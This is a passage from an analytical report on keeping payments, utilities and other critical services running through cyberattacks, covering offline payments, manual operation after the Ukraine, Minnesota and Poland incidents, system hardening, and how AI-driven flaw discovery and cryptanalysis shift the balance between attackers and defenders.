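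Sweden is also studying an offline version of Swish, its main mobile payment service. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) calls this a priority that would strengthen national sovereignty over payments. Offline card payments still follow the rules of two American networks, whereas Swedish banks own Swish.

### India's plan for an emergency system

Offline cards work for everyday purchases, but not for government salaries or large transfers between banks. In its 2022–23 annual report, the Reserve Bank of India proposed an emergency system for such payments, the Lightweight Payment and Settlement System, which it likened to a bunker. The system would use minimal hardware and software, need very few staff and run from any location. It would stay switched off until a war or disaster disabled the normal systems, and would then handle government and financial market payments, transfers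 between banks, and the supply of cash to banks.

A lightweight system could keep most of the money moving between India's institutions, but it would leave shoppers without UPI, the instant payment service that Indians use on their phones. India's system for large transfers handled about 350 million payments in the year to March 2026, or 11 a second on average. These were 0.12 percent of all payments by number but 68 percent by value. UPI accounts for nearly 86 percent of retail payments and carries about 9,500 payments a second, by Aiyar's count.

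Keeping the emergency system switched off in peacetime would help protect it, since nobody could break into it over a network. A small program also has fewer flaws for an attacker's AI to find. But the emergency system would need records of how much money each bank had when the main system failed. If intruders had already altered those records, it would start from false balances, unless staff regularly saved copies that nobody could change. Staff would also need practice with a system they rarely used.

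There is no public evidence that India has built the bunker system. The payments chapters of the Reserve Bank of India's annual reports for 2025 and 2026 don't mention it. The bank is instead testing an "alternate payment system" that would do everything its present central systems do. This would reduce India's dependence on outside suppliers, but a full-sized system needs far more equipment and staff than a bunker system.

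### Digital money without a network

Digital currency could in principle work like cash, passing from one phone or card to another without a bank in between. The obstacle is *double spending*, in which someone copies the data that makes up a digital coin and pays two shops with it. A central record prevents this online because the second shop can see that the coin has already been spent. Offline, the shop has to trust a protected chip in the payer's phone or card to delete the coin when sending it.

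If someone broke that protection, nobody would know until the devices reconnected. By then, shops might have spent the false money elsewhere, making it hard to decide who should bear the loss. If a criminal made 100,000 working copies of a full wallet with a 1,000-kronor limit, the copies could buy goods worth 100 million kronor. With an offline card, each payment can at least be traced to a bank account. A single flaw in the wallet's chip could also affect every device of the same model. A low limit reduces the damage, but people run out of money sooner.

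India already has a simpler service, UPI Lite, which keeps a small balance on the phone. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report* (2024) describes an offline version that passes payments between two phones held close together. The Reserve Bank's *Annual Report* (2025) gives the current limits as 1,000 rupees per payment and 5,000 per wallet. A full wallet therefore covers five payments of the largest size, and the owner needs a connection to top it up from a bank. China's digital yuan can also make some payments offline, and the European Central Bank has planned an offline form of the digital euro.

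### How much cash a country needs

Cash needs no network at all, and nobody can copy or delete it from abroad. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* advises households to keep 1,000 kronor per adult at home, enough for about a week of essential purchases. That figure allows a rough estimate for an imaginary country of 10 million people, under these assumptions:

- **Population:** 8 million of the 10 million are adults.
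- **Spending:** essential purchases cost 1,000 kronor per adult per week.
- **Circulation:** shops keep all the cash they take, so people can use each note only once.

Two weeks of purchases would then take 16 billion kronor (8 million × 1,000 × 2). Sweden, which has slightly more people, has had roughly 60 billion kronor of notes and coins in circulation in recent years, so this is a little over a quarter of the total. If shops returned their takings to the public after the first week, 8 billion would be enough.

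Sweden therefore seems to have enough cash, but much of it may be in the wrong places. If three in ten adults followed the advice exactly and the others had no cash, households would hold 2.4 billion kronor, or 15 percent of the need. The remaining 13.6 billion would have to come from banks. If the country had 2,000 cash machines and each served one person a minute for 16 hours a day, all 8 million adults could make one withdrawal in just over four days. At an average withdrawal of 1,700 kronor, each machine would pay out about 1.6 million kronor a day, and staff might have to refill it daily. But cash machines normally need a connection to the bank to check the customer's account, so they would probably fail in the same outage as the cards.

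Bank staff could instead hand out a fixed sum to anyone with identification and record it on paper. This would be difficult in Sweden, where most bank branches no longer handle cash and very few restaurants, shops or services accept it, RTÉ reports. In March 2026 the Riksbank's *Aino Bunge* (2026) welcomed a government bill that would let people pay in cash for certain essential goods and improve access to cash services. The Riksbank also recommends a mix of denominations, because a shop without change cannot sell a 40-krona loaf to someone with only a 500-krona note.

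Cash can outlast every other fallback if it keeps circulating. Purchases of 8 billion kronor a week would total 104 billion over three months, well over the amount of cash in Sweden. The cash would last that long only if shops used their takings to pay staff and suppliers, or if vans took the notes back to places where people could collect wages and pensions. Somebody would have to keep the accounts by hand, and the vans would need fuel.

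## Running power, water and other services by hand

If attackers take over a utility's control network, or the utility no longer trusts it, workers have to operate the equipment by hand on site. Several utilities have done this after real attacks, so there is better evidence for this fallback than for cutting a country's network links to other countries.

### What the crews do

A power company uses a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system to collect readings from its substations and send them commands. Substations change the voltage and use large switches called circuit breakers to connect and disconnect lines. Without SCADA, a dispatcher has to direct this work by voice.

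A crew member at the substation first turns a selector from "remote" to "local", so that the breaker no longer responds to commands sent over the network. The dispatcher names the breaker to close. The crew member repeats the order and the dispatcher confirms it, because switching on the wrong line can kill somebody who is repairing it. The crew member then closes the breaker with a button or lever and reports back. Both write down the time, and the dispatcher marks the change on a paper diagram of the grid.

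At a pumping station, an operator starts the pump from the pump's own panel, watches the level gauge and stops the pump before the tank overflows. Someone also has to test the water and adjust the chlorine.

SCADA typically refreshes its readings every few seconds, and phone calls are far slower. If each of 30 substations needs a four-minute call every hour, two dispatchers would be on the phone the whole time, and some of their readings would still be an hour old. An attacker could also use AI to imitate a dispatcher's voice, so crews need code words or a rule to call back on a known number.

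### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, describes this as the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. The American government attributes the attack to the Russian state.

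The intruders had got in at least six months earlier, through emailed Office documents containing malicious code. They stole passwords and used them to reach the control networks, where remote login apparently required no second proof of identity. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe operators watching their own cursors move across the screen as the intruders opened breakers at dozens of substations. The operators couldn't log back in because the intruders had changed the passwords.

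The intruders also tried to delay the repair. They ruined the software in the converters that pass commands to substation equipment, so operators could not have closed those breakers remotely even from a working control room. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded at least one company's customer line with thousands of calls.

Crews could still close the breakers by hand on site. SANS reports that they went to the substations, switched them to manual mode and restored power to everyone within three to six hours. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:35 pm and had reconnected all 80,000 of its affected customers by 6:56 pm.

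Remote control took far longer to restore. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, first issued two months after the attack, reported that all three companies were still running under constraints. Sobczak and Behr report that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

E&E News credits the quick recovery to the substations' Soviet-era manual controls and to crews who knew where to drive. The task was also fairly simple, because losing SCADA doesn't cause a blackout by itself. Breakers stay in position, so the crews mainly had to close the ones the intruders had opened. Mild weather helped too, with temperatures above 10°C in much of the country that day, compared with Kyiv's December average of about −2°C. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems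 manually.

### Norsk Hydro's paper orders

A ransomware attack in March 2019 forced the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro to work without its office computers. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. The company, which had about 35,000 employees at some 170 sites in 40 countries, refused to pay and went back to pen and paper for much of its work.

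After the cyberattack on Norsk Hydro, its smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. The division that presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames ran at about half its normal output in the first days. Its workers could operate many of the machines, but the orders were stored on the affected computers, so even workers with metal and power might not know what to make. Some plants worked from printed order lists, and retired employees came back to show colleagues the older methods. The attack cost the company around $70 million.

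A utility that wants to run its system by hand needs printed information as well as manual controls. A substation crew, for example, needs the grid diagram, breaker settings and phone list on paper, and someone has to replace them whenever the grid changes.

### What ran by hand in Minnesota

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted control technology at more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies judged Iran probably responsible. By mid-August, the government had not publicly named a culprit.

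Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, is the clearest case of manual recovery. Attackers shut down the controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant. The city drew on the water in its tower and asked residents to use less. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

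In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the attack affected equipment that communicates over the mobile phone network, including two water towers and several of the stations that pump sewage uphill. Crews kept the system running manually, and the city had its communications back by Tuesday afternoon (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*).

MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026) also quotes South St. Paul and Maple Plain. Both cities lost some automated controls and said that staff had maintained normal operations. Neither city described in its statement what the staff did. The two statements share several nearly identical phrases, so the cities probably worked from a common template. Few details about the other systems are public. The state counted a system as affected if investigators found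 malicious activity in its technology, whether or not service suffered, so many operators may have had little to do by hand.

Other states reported worse effects. The Hacker News (2026) describes a warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency about incidents in at least seven states. Attackers had changed the network addresses and passwords of small industrial controllers, so operators could no longer monitor or control them. Some systems lost pressure or flooded. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most affected utilities still kept running by switching to manual operation.

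Water is relatively easy to run by hand, because a tower stores it and gravity delivers it. If 1,700 people each use 380 litres a day, a full half-million-litre tower lasts them about 19 hours. Most power grids store far less relative to what they deliver. The attackers also chose easy targets, devices that were open to the internet and in some cases had factory passwords. The disruption was brief, so the episode is good evidence that small utilities can cope for a day or two, but it doesn't show that they could cope for three months.

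### How many people it takes

Restoring a grid by hand takes far fewer people than running it by hand. The following example uses the number of substations that Kyivoblenergo lost, but the other figures are invented.

- **Substations to staff:** 30
- **Crew at each:** 2 people, for safety around high voltage
- **Shifts:** 3 a day, 7 days a week
- **Working week:** 5 shifts per person
- **Qualified field workers:** 120

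To restore power after an attack, the company could send 15 two-person crews to two substations each. If travel and work take an hour per substation, the crews can finish in two hours. Staffing all 30 substations around the clock takes 1,260 shifts a week (30 substations × 2 people × 3 shifts × 7 days), or 252 people working five shifts each. The company's 120 workers can cover 600 shifts, enough for only 14 substations. With 12-hour shifts six days a week, they could cover 25, but nobody can work 72 hours a week for long.

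Fewer people could do the work if each crew drove between three neighbouring substations. That takes 84 people and leaves 36 for repairs, before allowing for illness and holidays. Responses would be slower, since a crew may be at the wrong site when a line fails. The same 84 people could instead permanently staff the ten substations that matter most to hospitals and other critical customers.

After a storm, a short-staffed utility borrows crews from its neighbours, but in a nationwide attack the neighbours would need their own crews. The 2015 attackers operated the breakers at three companies themselves, all within half an hour. AI agents could let a group of the same size attack hundreds of companies at once, while each crew can only be in one place at a time. Distance makes the shortage worse. Marty Edwards, who then led the American government's response team for industrial control systems,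 told E&E News that manual control is easier in one small region than for a company scattered across several states.

### Protection that software cannot override

Crews can close a breaker again, but they can't quickly repair a wrecked generator. The Conversation describes the Aurora test, a controlled experiment in which software permanently damaged a generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers. While the breaker is open, the generator drifts out of step with the grid. If the breaker then closes at the wrong moment, the grid wrenches the heavy rotor back into step.

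One kind of relay, an automatic switch, can prevent this. It compares the voltage on the two sides of the breaker and stops the breaker from closing until they match. Older versions use coils and moving parts instead of software, so there is no program for an intruder to change. Similarly, an *analogue trip* uses a circuit to compare a sensor's signal with a fixed limit and cut the power if the signal goes over it. A technician sets the limit with a screwdriver.

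The size of a part can also provide protection. Suppose a water plant treats 100 cubic metres an hour and needs 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, which is 100 grams an hour. An intruder who controlled a dosing pump that can deliver 5,000 grams an hour could raise the concentration to 50 milligrams per litre, ten times the World Health Organization's guideline value. A pump that can't exceed 300 grams an hour would limit the concentration to 3 milligrams per litre. But the intruder might slow the water to 20 cubic metres an hour, and then even the small pump could produce 15 milligrams per litre. The plant therefore also needs a mechanical flow switch that cuts the pump's power when the flow drops.

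These devices prevent destruction better than interruption, because an intruder can set off a trip on purpose. Interruption is usually preferable, since a generator that has tripped may be running again the same day, whereas a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive. The drawback in normal times is that someone has to visit the site to change a setting.

### From Danzig's argument to the law of 2019

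In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued that digital systems bring great benefits but are too complex to secure fully. He therefore recommended that countries give up some of those benefits in the few systems they can't do without. They could remove unnecessary functions, or make critical actions depend on people and non-digital devices as well as software.

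Idaho National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, has turned similar ideas into a procedure called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. A team first picks the few events the organisation could not survive. It then traces everything those events depend on, including suppliers and staff, and plans the attack as an enemy would. Finally, it changes the equipment, preferably by physical means, so that the attack can't cause the event. In the chlorine example, the team would start from poisoned water, discover that the dosing pump is oversized, and replace it.

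The method suits a defender with weaker AI because nobody has to guess which software flaw the attacker will find. Steffenson makes this argument for the laboratory in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. He points to the thousands of serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, and concludes that vital functions shouldn't depend on winning an endless contest over software flaws. The method aims to limit the worst consequences without disconnecting everything. Its first step is the weak point, because the team protects only against disasters it has thought of, and an attacker's AI may find others.

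Ukraine's experience helped persuade Congress to look at older technology. E&E News reported that an early version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act would have provided $11.5 million to study whether "analog and nondigital" controls could withstand remote attacks. Congress passed the act in December 2019 as part of the annual defence law. The act required a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories, a working group to evaluate the results, and a national engineering strategy, according to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*.

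The main results were documents. *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*, from the Department of Energy, lists 20 new categories of weakness in control systems, model network designs, a matrix of security standards and the engineering strategy, which appeared in 2022. Designers can use all of these, but there is no public sign that the act led utilities to install analogue devices on a large scale.

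The idea also had critics. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News in 2016 that reviving manual modes at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward", and that companies should patch their systems and write safer code. He added that few people in the world could carry out an attack like the one in Ukraine. This last point was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now that AI models can move from a compromised perimeter to a control network in minutes. Eric Spiegel, then head of Siemens USA, argued that a smarter grid prevents blackouts. He was right about everyday faults, and a utility can keep its smart controls while adding a few mechanical limits as a backup.

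### Where nobody can take over

Some equipment has no manual mode. In the newest substations, a data network replaces many of the copper wires between the control panel and the breaker, so a button on the panel may do nothing if the network is down. Many modern pumps get their power through an electronic drive, which is itself a computer. Operators can avoid such dependence when they buy equipment. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he has kept internet-connected controls out of his wastewater system because securing them would take too much time, money and expertise.

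Solar farms, batteries and most new wind turbines are harder to run by hand because they feed the grid through *inverters*, electronic devices that produce alternating current under software control. In a conventional power station, a heavy spinning turbine slows when demand exceeds supply. The energy stored in its rotation covers the gap for a few seconds while a governor, which can be purely mechanical, lets in more steam or water. Inverters have no spinning mass, though engineers can program them to imitate one.

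The difference shows in how fast the grid's frequency falls. With a normal frequency *f*, a shortfall *s* (as a share of the power supplied) and enough stored rotation to provide full power for *H* seconds, the initial rate of fall is

*f* × *s* ÷ (2*H*).

If a 50-hertz grid has a 5 percent supply shortfall and *H* is 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz a second. It reaches 49 hertz, where European grids start cutting customers off automatically, in about 4 seconds. If inverters have replaced most of the turbines and *H* is 1 second, it reaches that level in 0.8 seconds. A dispatcher with a telephone would be too slow in either case. Mechanical governors might respond in time in the first case, but in the second the grid depends on fast electronics, and therefore on software.

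There are also too many inverters to visit in person. It takes 200,000 rooftop solar systems of 5 kilowatts each to match one 1,000-megawatt power station. Larger sites are fewer but often have no staff, and attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms at once in December 2025.

Telecoms can't be run by hand, because telephone exchanges are now computers and nobody can connect thousands of calls manually. This threatens every other service that is being run by hand, since crews need to talk to their dispatchers. Many mobile masts have batteries that last only hours, so a long blackout would cut off the phones that crews need to restore power. A utility can protect itself with its own radio system and generators.

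Logistics companies can improvise for longer. When the NotPetya malware wiped the computers of the shipping company Maersk in 2017, staff handled about 80 percent of the usual volume without them, according to its chairman, while engineers rebuilt the systems in ten days. But many of Maersk's customers, ports and suppliers still had working computers. A supermarket chain whose suppliers had all lost their order systems would find it much harder to improvise.

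Hospitals can work from paper records, but they treat fewer patients that way. Ireland's health service shut down its computers after a ransomware attack in May 2021 and took about four months to restore them. Staff carried test results by hand and hospitals cancelled many appointments. Radiotherapy had no paper substitute, because software controls the dose and the shape of the beam.

The skills for manual work also disappear when nobody uses them. If 6 percent of the people who know how to run a plant by hand leave each year and the company trains no replacements, about 40 percent will remain after 15 years. E&E News recounts one engineer's memory of "Fred", who used to sleep at his substation and change a setting whenever someone asked. Keeping one person on site around the clock today would take at least five employees, each working five shifts a week, and they would need regular practice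 on live equipment to be useful in an emergency.

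## Hardening the systems that must stay connected

A country cannot disconnect every service and run it by hand. Wind and solar farms need remote control because most have no staff on site. Ports exchange cargo lists and customs forms with ships and companies abroad, and ministries pay pensions, collect taxes and run embassies online. Telecoms companies have the least choice because they sell connection. In December 2023 hackers wiped much of the core network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service. Ukrainian intelligence said the intruders had been inside the network since at least May.

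Such systems depend on hardening.

### Six measures and what they block

| Measure | Attack stage it blocks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing exposed devices | Entry | Attacks through the connections that remain |
| Splitting networks | Spreading | An intruder who controls the equipment that divides them |
| Faster patching | Entry and spreading through known flaws | Zero-days and stolen passwords |
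| Memory-safe code | Finding a flaw | Errors of logic and stolen passwords |
| Formally verified components | Finding a flaw | Errors in the specification or in the software around them |
| Quick rebuilding | The effect, by shortening it | Theft, and damage to machinery |

Removing exposed devices from the public internet is usually the cheapest measure. An operator looks for equipment that anyone on the internet can reach, then unplugs it or moves it behind a gateway that requires a password and a second proof of identity. Splitting a network limits what an intruder can reach from the first machine they break into.

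A patch reveals the flaw it fixes to anyone who compares the old program with the new one, so defenders have to install it before attackers can write an exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, cites research from 2017 in which experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit. If a port installs patches after 30 days, an attacker who needs 21 days to write the exploit has nine days to use it. If AI cuts the writing time to one day, the attacker has 29 days, and the port would have to patch within 10 days to be as safe as before.

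Memory-safe programming languages prevent a class of security flaws called memory errors. If a program written in an older language such as C reserves space for a 20-character name, a sender may be able to supply 200 characters. The extra characters overwrite adjacent memory, which can let the sender take over the program. A memory-safe language such as Rust checks the limit and blocks the overwrite. Google found that memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, after the company began writing most new code in safer languages. Substation controllers could take much longer to benefit, because they may run the same program for 20 years, while phones get new code every few months.

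Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a small program that isolates the other programs on a computer from each other. In a test for DARPA, an American military research agency, hackers started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer and could not break out into the flight controls. Proving seL4 correct took about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code, so engineers have reserved the method for small, critical components. AI models can now write proofs that a computer checks, which should reduce the work verification takes.

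### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the official account by CERT Polska, a national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, and the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. The attackers' relay network largely matched one used by a group known as Dragonfly or Berserk Bear, which the FBI links to Russia's FSB security service.

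Every affected farm used a FortiGate device as both its firewall and its gateway for remote access. The device's login was open to the internet and required only a password. For long periods, some of the devices also had flaws that let outsiders run their own code on them. Because companies in the industry often reuse passwords, one stolen login could have given access to several farms.

Many farms had divided their networks into VLANs, the virtual networks that Australia's cyber agency calls "minimally effective". The division didn't help, because the intruders had administrator rights on the device that enforced it. They probably used those rights to get an account with access to every part of the network.

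Much of the equipment inside still had its factory passwords. The attackers logged in to Hitachi controllers and installed corrupted firmware, the built-in software, which made the devices restart endlessly. They also reset other devices and gave them unreachable network addresses to slow the repairs.

The best evidence for basic hardening comes from the computers that display a substation's status. The attackers got into those that had the default password and used a program to destroy the data. They failed to guess the passwords that somebody had changed, and those computers survived. Better AI would hardly have helped them guess. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, so an attacker trying a thousand a second would need about 100 billion years to try them all.

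Other protections needed more than one step. Newer Hitachi firmware could check that an update was genuine, but nobody had turned the check on. Attackers could also bypass the check through a known flaw, which Hitachi had fixed only in a version newer than any the farms were running.

Suspicious activity at the heat and power plant began in March 2025. The attackers later came in through remote-access accounts that needed no second proof of identity, and they took control of the system that manages accounts on the plant's Windows computers. On 29 December they used that system to send out a wiper, a program that destroys files. Antivirus software missed it, but a second security program had placed decoy files on the computers. When it detected changes to those files, it stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines. A modified version failed later the same day. The behaviour monitoring saved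 the data, though a second login check might have kept the attackers out.

American agencies drew similar lessons. They told operators to change default passwords immediately and require suppliers to enforce such changes, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

Basic measures would not have closed every path. In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant that involved a private APN, a closed section of a mobile phone network. *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a wind farm's mobile router that met the grid operator's requirements and no longer had its default password. But the router was also cabled to a network run by the hacked firewall, and the requirements didn't cover its administration page. An operator that mapped every connection might have found this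 one.

The attackers showed little sign of using advanced AI. Their sabotage of the farms was partly automated and went through network addresses in order. When it failed on one device, it skipped the rest of that segment, whereas an AI agent could have tried another way in. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the wiper used against the manufacturer, and that part ran slower than overwriting whole files would have.

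### When more effort helps the attacker

Default passwords are easy to fix once somebody decides to. Unknown flaws are harder to fix, because AI helps both attackers and defenders look for them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some conflicts, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

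A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and each side has the same independent chance *p* of finding any one of them. The defender fixes a share *r* of what it finds. The attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has not fixed, so the chance that a given flaw is usable is

*p* × (1 − *r* × *p*).

The table gives the chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw.

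| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defender fixes everything it finds | Defender fixes 90% | Defender fixes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 68.1% | Over 99.9% |

When both sides search poorly, the attacker rarely finds a flaw. When each side finds about 50 percent of the flaws, the attacker almost always finds at least one that the defender missed. When each finds 99 percent, the defender misses almost none, and the attacker's chance of finding an unfixed flaw falls back to about what it was when both searched poorly, provided the defender fixes what it finds. If the defender fixes half or less of what it finds, better searching on both sides always helps the attacker.

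Andrew Lohn of CSET, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect, many of them more complex, and it will speed up the search for flaws. It may also help engineers design systems with fewer flaws. Lohn points out that "balance" can refer to cost, difficulty, damage or coercion. The distinction matters for a state under threat because defence could become cheaper on average while one successful attack still did enough damage to coerce it.

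In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) gives more weight to the danger. Defenders have long used machine learning to spot intruders and malicious files, and they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. But newer models ease attackers' shortage of skilled people. Defenders also have to make sure that a tool or patch won't break a working system, whereas attackers can tolerate many failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers can make equally good use of a tool built to help defenders find flaws.

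### Project Glasswing and the missing patches

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic concludes that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, report and patch them.

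A message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's count for that day. The company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6 percent. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write fixes.

Progress over the summer was slow. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8 percent of all findings. Maintainers had received reports of another 2,096 flaws that had no confirmed fix. The number of fixes had grown by about one a day since May, and at that rate fixing those 2,096 flaws would take nearly six years.

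These counts understate what defenders have achieved. Glasswing's partners can repair their own products without reporting it there, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone, and some findings may turn out harmless. But a patch protects a system only after its operator installs it. The Polish farms were still running old firmware, and operators can update many industrial devices only while the plant is stopped.

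On this evidence, AI has moved open-source software towards the bottom right of the table, where both sides find most flaws and defenders fix few of them. This judgement applies to 2026 and could change if AI models also write, test and install most of the patches. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter urging companies to use the "defenders' window" while it lasts, as reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The companies that signed sell the tools they recommend. The signatories also predict more attacks, and more complex ones, in the coming months.

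### States without the best models

Access to the best defensive AI is uneven. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that Glasswing expanded to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world's governments. Governments outside the project still benefit when a widely used program is patched, but nobody in the project is likely to look for flaws in a small country's tax software or the controllers in its waterworks.

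Suppose an attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws in the earlier example, while a defender with weaker AI finds 50 percent and fixes all of those. The attacker then has a 99.7 percent chance of having at least one usable flaw, compared with 61 percent if the defender had searched equally well. The example assumes the two sides search independently. If both used the same model, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. A rival with a better private model would have an advantage over the defender, since it could find flaws that every public model misses.

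The weaker state can improve its odds by having less to attack. If removing exposed devices and unnecessary programs left one flaw within reach instead of 10, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 99.7 to 45 percent, even if the defender got no better at finding flaws. Such a state should therefore remove software first. It can then use a downloadable model to search for flaws in what is left. These models trail the leading ones by some months, but the state has the advantage of holding the source code of its own systems.

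Disconnecting from foreign networks makes the shortage worse. Patches normally arrive over the internet, and many security programs rely on their makers' servers for updates and analysis. A country that cuts its links loses both, as well as any AI it rents from abroad. Every patch published elsewhere also shows attackers a flaw that the country still has. Government staff abroad or at a guarded gateway could download patches, test them, and pass them in through an inward-pointing data diode. This is slower than updating directly. The team also needs people who know the power and water systems, because a bad patch can stop a service as effectively as an attack.

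### Ukraine's data abroad

Ukrainian law used to require many state bodies to keep their data on servers inside the country. A week before Russia invaded in 2022, parliament changed the rules so that these bodies could use foreign cloud services, which rent out storage and computing in large data centres. Officials then copied registers and other records abroad, partly over the internet and partly on rugged storage devices that Amazon sent. By December 2022, Amazon had moved about 10 million gigabytes for the government and other Ukrainian organisations.

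In *Defending Ukraine* (2022), Microsoft reports that an early Russian cruise missile hit a government data centre and that Russia aimed data-wiping programs at servers inside the country. Microsoft concludes that the government kept working because data centres across Europe held its records. Microsoft was selling and donating data-centre services, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the missile threat was real, and hardening computer systems would not have protected a building in Kyiv from it.

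This strategy also lets a state that is behind in AI benefit from an ally's lead. A large cloud company employs more security specialists than most governments, installs patches quickly and can use the best models on its own systems. An attacker that wants to destroy the records by force would also have to strike data centres in several countries, some of them NATO members.

This depends on having such an ally and staying connected to it. Iran could not have moved its banking records to American companies, and a country whose rival is home to the leading cloud providers would give that rival its data by using them. The provider may also withdraw, or its government may order it to. Moving data doesn't protect the passwords that give access to it. In Poland, the attackers stole logins from local networks, tried them on cloud accounts, and downloaded emails and files about industrial control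 systems.

A state can combine the two approaches by keeping a full copy abroad and another at home that can run without foreign links. It then has to protect both copies and decide which is correct if an attacker alters one.

### Encrypted links and AI that finds mathematical flaws

Dispersed services often have to communicate over lines they don't own, so the CI Fortify guide accepts encrypted links through a telecoms company. An attacker has to reach a dedicated cable or the equipment at its ends to compromise it, whereas an encrypted link can pass through equipment an attacker controls and stays safe only while nobody can break the encryption.

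RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes that were multiplied to produce a large number. Finding that 3,233 is 53 × 61 takes a few minutes on paper. No known method can factor a 617-digit number, the size of a 2,048-bit key, on an ordinary computer in anything close to a practical time.

AI has begun to improve on the known methods of attacking cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affects systems in use. According to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number in September, 16 days after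 the previous record was set.

In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the computing needed to attack 1,024-bit RSA, one for forging a digital signature and one for factoring keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. By the usual estimate they take about 4 billion times as much computing to break (2¹¹² steps instead of 2⁸⁰), so even an attack that made the shorter keys a million times easier to break would leave a wide margin. The danger is to old equipment that still uses short keys and can't handle longer ones.

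The findings disclosed in December may matter more, but the public knows little about them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so correcting a programming error won't remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are keeping their methods secret. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued three days earlier, the White House cyber office and two agencies also found no "immediate and widespread threat".

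Neither statement names an algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from outside specialists. Several suspect a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, another method that websites rely on. Nobody has confirmed this, and a method that cryptographers call "broken" may still be impractical to attack. The secrecy puts states without an AI lead at a disadvantage, because the American government knows which methods to replace first and most other governments can only guess. A rival's laboratory could also make the same discoveries and tell nobody.

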